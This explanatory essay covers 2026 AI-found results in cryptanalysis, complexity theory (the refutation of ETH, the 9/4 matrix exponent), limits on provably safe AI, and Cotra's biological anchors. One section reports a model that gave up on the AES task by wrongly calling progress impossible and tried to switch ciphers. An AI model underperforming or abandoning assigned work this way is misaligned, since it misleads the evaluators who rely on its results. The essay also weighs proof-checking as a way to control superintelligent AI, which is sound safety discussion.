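The best attacks on seven rounds are meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker calculates in advance the possible states of the data partway through the cipher and stores them in a huge table, then works backward from encrypted messages to look for a match. This saves time but uses more memory. At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 values for an unknown quantity, looking up each one in the table. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 values, so one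 lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the model found other savings to make up for it. The overall speedup is 200 to 800 times, depending on how the running time is measured.

Green calls this a modest improvement on work from 2013. The new attack takes 2^89 cipher operations, far fewer than the 2^128 needed to try every key. But it also requires 2^105 chosen messages, so the victim would have to do about 65,000 times as much work as the attacker, and the improvement reduces only the attacker's work. Green adds that the speedup is uncertain because it comes from an analysis on paper and nobody can run the attack to time it.

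Mythos Preview made a much larger gain against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The full cipher has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 units of work, far too much to carry out in practice. Anthropic reports that the new attack uses fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages, or about a billion, and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers can choose a key at random and check that the attack recovers it, so they are more confident in this result than in the one on AES. When they announced it, they had not yet worked out exactly how many messages the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, or how it extends to 14 rounds.

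The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, where published attacks had needed more than 2^70 message pairs. Its attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 improved on earlier ones by less than a factor of ten.

These results only partly fit what Green expects, which is that ciphers like AES will resist AI better than public-key schemes. Designers can make ciphers like AES as messy as they like, but a public-key scheme needs a tidy mathematical object that is easy to use in one direction and hard to reverse without the secret. People have found only a handful of such objects, and Green doubts that enough researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks. HAWK is a good example of a public-key scheme for which a better attack existed. The gain was even bigger for LEA, which is a cipher of the messier kind,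 though the attack still falls 11 rounds short of the full cipher.

### The price of a discovery and the meaning of a failure

Recovering one HAWK-256 key takes 355 core-hours, which would cost about $18 at an illustrative rental price of five cents per core-hour. Finding the method took 60 hours of model work and cost about $100,000, more than 5,000 times as much. Anthropic spent roughly the same amount on AES, but no budget would be enough to carry out the resulting attack.

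The $100,000 excludes the compute used to train the model and the human labor of checking its results. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but Anthropic's researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate it and write it up. Green regards checking as the new bottleneck. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. If an attack is too large to run, someone has to follow the argument, and in Green's experience models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real.

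The model nearly missed the AES result because it initially treated improving on known attacks as impossible. After a researcher complained, it rewrote its own instructions, but it still needed three more prompts and at one point tried to switch to a different cipher. With HAWK, one instance of the model similarly rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second instance working on the same idea made it work.

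A negative evaluation result therefore depends on the prompts, tools and token limit as well as the model. It is weak evidence for a lower bound on the compute a capability requires unless the evaluators also say how hard they tried to get the model to succeed.

Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, urged AI companies in November to report unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones and to give academic researchers access to their strongest models, according to Coin Insider. Anthropic has worked with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin to build CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing models more systematically. A shared set of problems makes models easier to compare, but a more persistent tester might still be able to raise a low score.

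### The lattice papers of November 30

HAWK was only a candidate standard, but on November 30 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST had already adopted to replace schemes vulnerable to quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found the results.

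Both standards rely on structured lattices. The underlying problem, learning with errors, resembles solving a long list of linear equations in which someone has slightly altered every answer. An unstructured version defines the equations with a large table of unrelated numbers, while a structured version uses an algebraic rule to generate the equations from a much shorter list. The rule makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

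The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits it. For certain structured problems, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. It is therefore faster than earlier methods on large enough problems, but Anthropic says it is dramatically slower at the key sizes people use.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). When n is 256, the old method needs 2^256 steps and the new one 2^1280, so the new method doesn't help an attacker whose target has n = 256. The new method still needs more steps when n is 2,048. When n is 4,096, it needs 2^2880 steps and the old method needs 2^4096, and the gap widens as n grows.

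The best account of how much compute the attack needs comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, including Green and Peikert. Anthropic had shown its results to several members on November 16. The group found that the attack falls far short of compromising the NIST standards, in a statement that thezvi quotes at length in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who co-wrote the group's assessment, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

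Some press reports wrongly gave the attack's requirements in qubits instead of operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said that the attack would need a computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of qubits measures a computer's size, and even a small computer can perform many operations if it runs for long enough. No computer could run for long enough to complete this attack, since even one that performed 2^100 operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^159 operations.

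ML-KEM and ML-DSA also don't scale in the way that would favor the new algorithm. They build their lattices from blocks of a fixed size, n = 256, and reach higher security levels by using more blocks. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains that security against a quantum attack would grow much more slowly than believed only if designers made the blocks larger.

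The other three papers were more reassuring. They relate the difficulty of one lattice problem to that of another and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Anthropic said they raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, while the quantum algorithm lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. It also reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The review group accepted this as meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes are secure. The AES story is a reason to ask how much effort went into those unsuccessful searches. The group urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they put into each.

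Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic released computer-checked versions of the papers' main claims in Lean, a language for machine-verifiable proofs. This removes much of the checking work that Green described, but only for the mathematics. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) points out that a verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. Somebody still has to calculate the computing resources the algorithm would need to attack a real key.

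Cryptographers disagree more about how long the attack will remain impractical than about how much computing it takes today. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, told NPR that the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers larger than the Earth. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worried that later technology could exploit the weakness, given how quickly AI is advancing in mathematics. Justin Drake, a researcher on the Ethereum cryptocurrency, called the attack's constants "impractical, even galactic" in The Block but added that large constants have tended to shrink.

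The review group expects improvements soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group considers it an open question whether these improvements will ever make the actual standards easier to break. Attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers have also become slightly faster by building on OpenAI's 2026 algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT.

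For now, the group recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. AI may also be reducing the resources needed. A November 23 paper used AI-assisted optimization to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. The group also advises combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that an attack on one does not expose everything.

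### The December warning and the joint statement

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. A separate statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said these discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" (Freedom Bunker, *Adversaries Are Already Collecting*, 2026). It also said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

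The two messages are compatible, because encrypted data can stay valuable for years. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data they cannot yet read, hoping to decrypt it later. Whether a secret stays safe for twenty years depends on how much compute the best attack needs at any time in those years. Replacing cryptography is also slow. The NSA told operators to list every place where their systems use it and to plan to replace hardware they cannot update, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

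Because of the timing, many readers thought the government's December 2 warning was about the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI corrected this in a joint statement on December 5, which OpenAI published. Researchers at the two companies, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not programming mistakes that a software update could fix. The companies said that the warning referred to these findings, which were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. NIST had said on December 3 that it still considered those standards secure, according to Ta Nea's *Σε Red Code η Ουάσιγκτον* (2026).

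The companies also said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any scheme, describe a method or say when they made the discoveries. They also did not say how much computation an attack needed before or after the discoveries, or whether it would need a quantum computer. Outsiders therefore cannot use the statement to revise the security level of any particular scheme. They do know that at least one scheme is less secure than its published level led users to believe. They also know that both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

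Cryptographers normally test schemes in public. Anthropic had followed that practice with HAWK, whose designers saw the attack in June, before its publication in July. This time, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had gone further and asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

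The only public hint about compute is secondhand. According to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), Axios reported on December 6 that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. "Enough compute" could mean the amount needed to run models until they find a method, or the amount needed to carry out an attack they already have. Neither company has published a figure for either.

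## Hardness assumptions in computer science: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use is hard to break. Similarly, for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, computer scientists know only slow algorithms and cannot prove that no fast one exists. So they assume that one well-studied problem is hard and prove that other problems are at least as hard. One of the most widely used assumptions was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false.

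### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions, called clauses. Each clause joins up to three variables, or their opposites, with "or". Here is a small example with the variables a, b and c:

- a or b or c
- (not a) or (not b) or c
- a or b or (not c)

The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Three variables allow 2^3 = 8 combinations, and each of these clauses rules out one. The first rules out making all three false, the second rules out a and b true with c false, and the third rules out a and b false with c true. The other five combinations satisfy every clause.

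In a larger formula, each three-variable clause rules out an eighth of the combinations, and these eighths overlap in complicated ways. A hundred variables allow 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, but cleverer methods avoid trying them all. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), the best guarantee before October 2026 for a method that uses no randomness was about 2^(0.4092n) steps for n variables, or about 2^41 steps for 100 variables.

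Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH as a limit on how far such improvements could go:

For some constant δ greater than zero, no algorithm solves every n-variable instance of 3-SAT in 2^(δn) steps.

Researchers might still reduce 0.4092 to 0.3 or 0.1, but ETH implied that they could never get it arbitrarily close to zero. ETH concerned only the hardest formulas. Engineers routinely solve 3-SAT formulas with many thousands of variables when they check chip designs, because those formulas contain patterns that software can exploit.

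Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible exponent approaches n as the permitted clause length grows, so trying every combination becomes close to optimal.

### Conditional lower bounds

A reduction turns ETH into a statement about a different problem, such as Independent Set, the problem of finding how many points one can choose in a network without choosing two that are linked. The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with three points for each clause, one for each of its entries. It links the three points to each other, and it also links every pair of points that contradict each other, such as "a" and "not a".

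The example above gives a network of nine points. If three of these points have no links between them, they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, so making those entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any solution of the formula gives three such points. In general, a formula with m clauses has a solution exactly when its network has m points with no links between them.

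Suppose a formula with n variables has 4n clauses, so its network has N = 3 × 4n = 12n points. An algorithm that solved Independent Set in 2^(δN/12) steps would then solve the formula in 2^(δn) steps, which would contradict ETH. Some formulas have far more clauses, but the sparsification lemma shows how to break them into formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n, with little enough extra computation that the argument still holds. So if ETH is true, Independent Set also takes exponential time, a result known as a conditional lower bound.

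The bound gets weaker when the reduction makes the problem larger. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists reductions that turn a formula into a problem on a flat map whose size is the square of the formula's. For those problems, ETH ruled out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than the square root of the map's size.

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers assumed ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The bounds in those papers all relied on ETH, so they all lose their support if it is false.

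### The refutation

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that counts exactly how many combinations satisfy a formula with clauses of fixed length. It uses no randomness and only a polynomial amount of memory, UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports. Counting the solutions also settles whether any exist. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both companies' algorithms as

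2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The O stands for a factor that does not depend on n. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below δn for every δ above zero, which refutes ETH. Because the bound holds for every fixed clause length, SETH is false as well. The question of P versus NP remains open, since it depends on whether 3-SAT has a far faster algorithm, one whose running time is a fixed power of n.

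OpenAI's model found its proof on October 16, and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker running time than the paper, but it still refutes ETH, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on the same day, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in his October 2026 post *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcements.

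Anthropic's model generated 14 million tokens to find the algorithm. If the model had a trillion active parameters (again an illustrative figure), generating them took about 2 × 10^12 × 1.4 × 10^7 = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 25 hours on one A100 chip at full speed. This excludes training and any failed attempts, but it is very little compute for a result that overturned a 27-year-old assumption.

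As Majdoddin describes it, Anthropic's algorithm divides the clauses into groups and gives each group its own copies of the variables it mentions. To count the solutions, it must add up the contributions of all settings of the copies, while requiring that copies of the same variable agree. Doing this directly takes a number of steps exponential in the number of shared bits. The algorithm instead rewrites the agreement tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, and evaluates each term in fewer steps by choosing which groups to merge first. It then does the same with the merged groups.

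Each round of this trick divides the exponent by about √2 but requires at least squaring the number of groups. Halving the exponent takes two rounds, which raise the number of groups to at least its fourth power. This growth produces the √(log n) in the running time and makes the algorithm useless in practice.

### Where the new algorithm overtakes the old ones

The exponent falls very slowly. The figures here assume that the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. For 1,000 variables, the formula gives an exponent of about 1.05n, which is worse than trying every combination. For 2^100 variables it gives 0.66n, still worse than the older 0.4092n. It reaches 0.13n at 2^10,000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

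The real constants make matters worse. Majdoddin calculated the size at which Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the published algorithm needs about 2^33,858 clauses, and his improvements reduce that to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates that the improved version needs about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. He estimates that OpenAI's algorithm has even larger crossover points.

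These figures omit some smaller overheads, so the true crossover points are higher. Better engineering of the same idea would not make the algorithm practical. Majdoddin defines a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and argues that none of them can reach a crossover on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, though a different kind of algorithm might.

The refutation of ETH does not make AES vulnerable, although Geekweek suggests that the discovery could eventually threaten encryption. An attacker can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs variables for the intermediate steps as well as for the key. If a formula for AES-128 had 10,000 variables, the older guarantee would allow 2^4092 steps, whereas trying every key takes 2^128. ETH therefore never protected AES in practice. The ideas behind the discovery may matter more for problems with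 a suitable structure, such as those based on lattices.

### Results that are false and results that lost their support

If ETH is false, a theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard" is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think that the problem is hard. Such theorems represent 3-SAT as an instance of the problem, so the problem is hard if 3-SAT is. Whether a faster algorithm for 3-SAT also makes the problem easier depends on a reduction in the opposite direction, which represents the problem as 3-SAT without making it much larger.

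Independent Set is one of these, and so is Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for both, so the claims that they require exponential time are false.

Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k links can divide a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Cao and Chen had conjectured that it has an algorithm subexponential in k, and others had refuted the conjecture by assuming ETH. The October result invalidated that refutation but did not prove the conjecture, because the known ways of writing the problem as 3-SAT produced formulas that were too large. A few weeks later, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proved the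 conjecture by another route, which showed that the old lower bound is false.

Other bounds are still in that intermediate position. Some problems ask for a connected set of points, meaning one can travel between any two without leaving the set. A natural way to express this in 3-SAT is to record, for each point, a neighbor on the route back to a starting point. Recording one of n points takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. The exponent in the October algorithm's running time is then about n × √(log n) × log log n, which is larger than n, so the algorithm is slower than trying every set of points. Nobody knows whether these problems have subexponential algorithms, but ETH no longer gives a reason to doubt that they do.

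Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old bounds hold almost unchanged under a weaker assumption. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. An algorithm taking 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it, but the October algorithms do not, because their exponent, n × log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other such power. Under this hypothesis, there is still no algorithm that solves Independent Set on N points in 2^(N^0.99) steps.

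The replacement is also unproved, and Brunner and colleagues list further hypotheses to use if it proves false. Expert agreement about such assumptions deserves only moderate trust. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted ETH for years and said he "felt vindicated", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Paturi, who helped propose ETH, said he was surprised.

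### A faulty proof and two sound ones

Researchers assume these limits because no one has managed to prove them. *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search*, a 2025 paper by Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou, is an example of how such proofs usually go wrong. It constructs puzzles that a small change can switch from solvable to unsolvable, and argues that no algorithm can tell the two apart without searching essentially every combination. If correct, the argument would have settled P versus NP.

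Eric Allender of Rutgers University and Ryan Williams replied that the proof assumes, without justification, that an algorithm must divide the puzzle into smaller puzzles of the same kind and solve those. Many algorithms work this way, but a lower bound has to hold for every algorithm that solves the puzzle.

A simpler puzzle shows why the assumption matters. It has 100 unknown bits and 100 equations, each stating whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. There are again 2^100 combinations, and changing one equation can leave the puzzle with no solution. Yet a computer can solve it in about a million steps, without searching the combinations, by adding equations together to eliminate unknowns, as students do in school algebra.

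Xu and Zhou's flawed proof gives no reason to believe their conclusion, but the October algorithms do not show that the conclusion is false. Those algorithms apply to clauses of fixed length, whereas the paper used clauses whose length grows. Brunner and colleagues note that a hypothesis close to the paper's claim remains open for clauses of unlimited length.

Sound lower bounds do exist, and AI models proved two notable ones in November 2026. One concerns the multiplication of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), the main operation in training AI models. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the method taught in school takes n^3 multiplications, because each of the n^2 entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces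 the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

Decades of further work reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25) in October and a proof on November 24 that no method can do better (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). Researchers had therefore underestimated how fast algorithms for 3-SAT could be, and many had overestimated how fast they could be for matrix multiplication.

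The other bound concerns the permanent, a number calculated by adding up products of a matrix's entries. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, the full sum has more than six billion terms. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model proved that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979.

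Both proofs cover every possible method, where a method is defined as a sequence of arithmetic operations on the matrix's entries. Real computers can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, and neither theorem rules out every shortcut that does this.

### Why training costs stay the same

Most of the compute used to train AI models goes on matrix multiplication, so an exponent of 9/4 could in theory greatly reduce it. GPT-3 represents each token as 12,288 numbers. Multiplying two square matrices of that width takes about 1.9 × 10^12 multiplications by the school method. If the new method had no extra overhead, reducing the exponent from 3 to 9/4 would divide this by 12,288^0.75, or about 1,200.

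But, as with 3-SAT, the exponent says nothing about overhead. If the new method performed a million times as many operations as the school method for each unit in its formula, it would break even only when

n^(3/4) = 10^6, or n = 10^8

A single matrix of that size has 10^16 entries, about 60,000 times GPT-3's parameter count. The factor of a million is an illustration, but developers scale up models largely by adding layers and training on more tokens, which adds multiplications of moderate size.

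Hardware also makes it harder for other algorithms to replace the school method of multiplying matrices. AI chips contain circuits built for the school method, and algorithms that rearrange the calculation often move more data and accumulate larger rounding errors. Strassen's method has a small overhead and has been available since 1969, but developers still generally train models with the school method.

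The lower bound of 9/4 applies to the exact product of any two matrices, so it does not set a minimum for training compute either. Without violating the theorem, a developer might get the same capability with less compute by using a smaller model, leaving part of it inactive for each token or accepting approximate answers.

### Mathematical limits on a superintelligence

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems* that mathematics can constrain even an AI far more intelligent than people, because no system can do what is provably impossible. They propose running powerful AI only on hardware and software that come with a proof that they meet a safety specification. An AI could do the hard work of finding the proof, and a simple program that people trust could check it.

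The first step of this argument is correct, but it applies only to proven limits. Many of the limits people have in mind are assumptions.

| Limit | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time pad hides a message's contents | Proved | Random keys as long as the message, kept secret and used once |
| No program can predict whether every program will stop | Proved | All programs together; many individual cases are easy |
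| Matrix multiplication has an exponent of 9/4 | Proved | Arithmetic methods on very large matrices |
| The permanent has no polynomial-size formula or circuit | Proved | Additions and multiplications only |
| 3-SAT takes 2^(δn) steps for some δ above zero | Disproved | The hardest formulas |
| 3-SAT has no 2^(n^(1−ε)) algorithm | Assumed | The hardest formulas |
| Breaking RSA, AES or lattice schemes takes infeasible amounts of computation | Assumed | Particular key sizes and the best known attacks |

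In 2026, AI models well short of superintelligence got around ETH, which would have looked like a reasonable choice for a list of limits that a superintelligence could not get around. A safety plan that depends on one of these assumed limits assumes that no better algorithm exists, but a more capable AI might find one.

The proved limits are reliable, but they rarely prevent anything dangerous. An attacker does not need to compute the permanent of a huge matrix or predict, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The one-time pad does protect a real secret, but an attacker can still steal the key or trick someone into revealing the message.

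Proof checking is the strongest remaining part of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. A correctly built checker rejects every invalid proof, no matter how intelligent the system that wrote it, and this does not depend on any problem being hard to compute. Results from 2026 also weaken the old practical objection that proofs about real systems take too much human labor. OpenAI had a Lean version of its ETH proof a day after finding the result. NDTV reports that Claude, working largely on its own, completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

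However, a proof checker such as Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended, as Anthropic warned when it released its work on the permanent. Experts can check this for a theorem about matrices by comparing a few definitions with the standard ones. For a powerful AI system, somebody would have to define unacceptable harm precisely enough for a computer to reason about it, and describe the hardware accurately enough to include physical tampering. If the system also relied on digital signatures to recognize its operators, its safety would depend on the assumption in the last row of the table.

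## The biological anchors estimate of compute for human-level AI

No theorem gives the amount of compute that human-level AI needs. The only working example of human-level intelligence is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, so forecasters have tried to estimate the brain's computation in FLOP and work out from that what an AI developer would need. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Her median date for AI that transforms the world was about 2050. That now looks too late, mostly because of one number that she had spent little time on.

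### How fast the brain computes

Cotra relied on a 2020 study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the answer.

He gives most weight to modeling the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between 10^13 FLOP per second (10^14 × 0.1 × 1) and 10^17 FLOP per second (10^15 × 1 × 100).

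Another method takes the compute that software uses to imitate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. A third method uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, which caps the brain's operations per second if each one erases at least one bit. A fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information brain cells send each other.

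Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Three or four A100 chips can perform 10^15 operations per second, though matching the brain would also require enough memory and the right software. His figures are upper bounds, since the most efficient way to do what a brain does may not resemble a brain. They also cover only running a mind, and training one takes far more compute.

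### Six ways to count the brain's training

Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020. She defined this as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimate uses the human brain as a reference, so it depends on what counts as the brain's training. She gave weight to six interpretations, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

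The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes from birth to age 32. That is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second it comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra assumed that human engineers would do worse than nature, which raised the figure to about 10^27. She still thought this was far too low, partly because it implied a good chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, would already be transformative. Her final median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP.

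The three neural network anchors instead estimate the compute needed to train an artificial network that does as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company. Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that amount is three or four words.

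The training compute is then

FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose the model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^14 examples. Training then takes 3 × 10^31 FLOP with a horizon of 30 seconds, and 3 × 10^34 FLOP with a horizon of 30,000 seconds (about eight hours). These inputs are illustrative, but they give results close to Cotra's medians.

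Under the genome anchor, the model has the brain's processing speed but only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. GPT-3 has more than 200 times as many parameters. The rationale is that evolution adjusted the genome, and it took years of life to show whether each adjustment helped. If one example lasts three years (10^8 seconds), then 10^33 FLOP is enough for about a billion examples at 10^16 FLOP per second.

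The evolution anchor adds up all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total of 10^41 FLOP is equivalent to about 5,000 operations per second per animal over 600 million years.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
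| Lifetime | One person's learning to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Few parameters, feedback after years | 1 to 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

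Where the table gives two figures, Cotra's text and Epoch AI's summary differ. The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the key graphics widely.

The neural network anchors were her central guesses, with 65 percent of the weight between them. The lifetime anchor served as the low end and the evolution anchor as the high end, but neither is a strict limit. A better learning algorithm than the brain's could train a mind with less than one lifetime of computation. Evolution took place in the natural world, but a developer rerunning it on a computer would have to simulate an environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the 10^41 figure leaves out the compute for this simulation, so even that much might not be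 enough.

### From FLOP to a date

Cotra then asked when somebody could afford the training. She assumed the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

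The medium-horizon anchor shows how these combine. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $3 × 10^17, more than 3,000 times the world's annual output. By 2050, the price of computation would have halved 12 times, making it about 4,000 times cheaper. Cotra thought better algorithms could reduce the computation needed for this anchor by at most a factor of about 1,000. Together, these reductions would lower the cost of the run to about $75 billion. One percent of the US economy was already about $210 billion in 2020, so the run would become affordable a few years before 2050.

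Cotra did this for each anchor, with a wide range around each median, and combined the results according to their weights. This gave a chance of about 8 percent that the training would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Cotra thought these figures overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when a shortage of data or slow testing might hold developers back, and understated it for later decades, when researchers would probably have found another way to build it.

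### Whether a brain can bound a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He points out that the brain uses 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about it.

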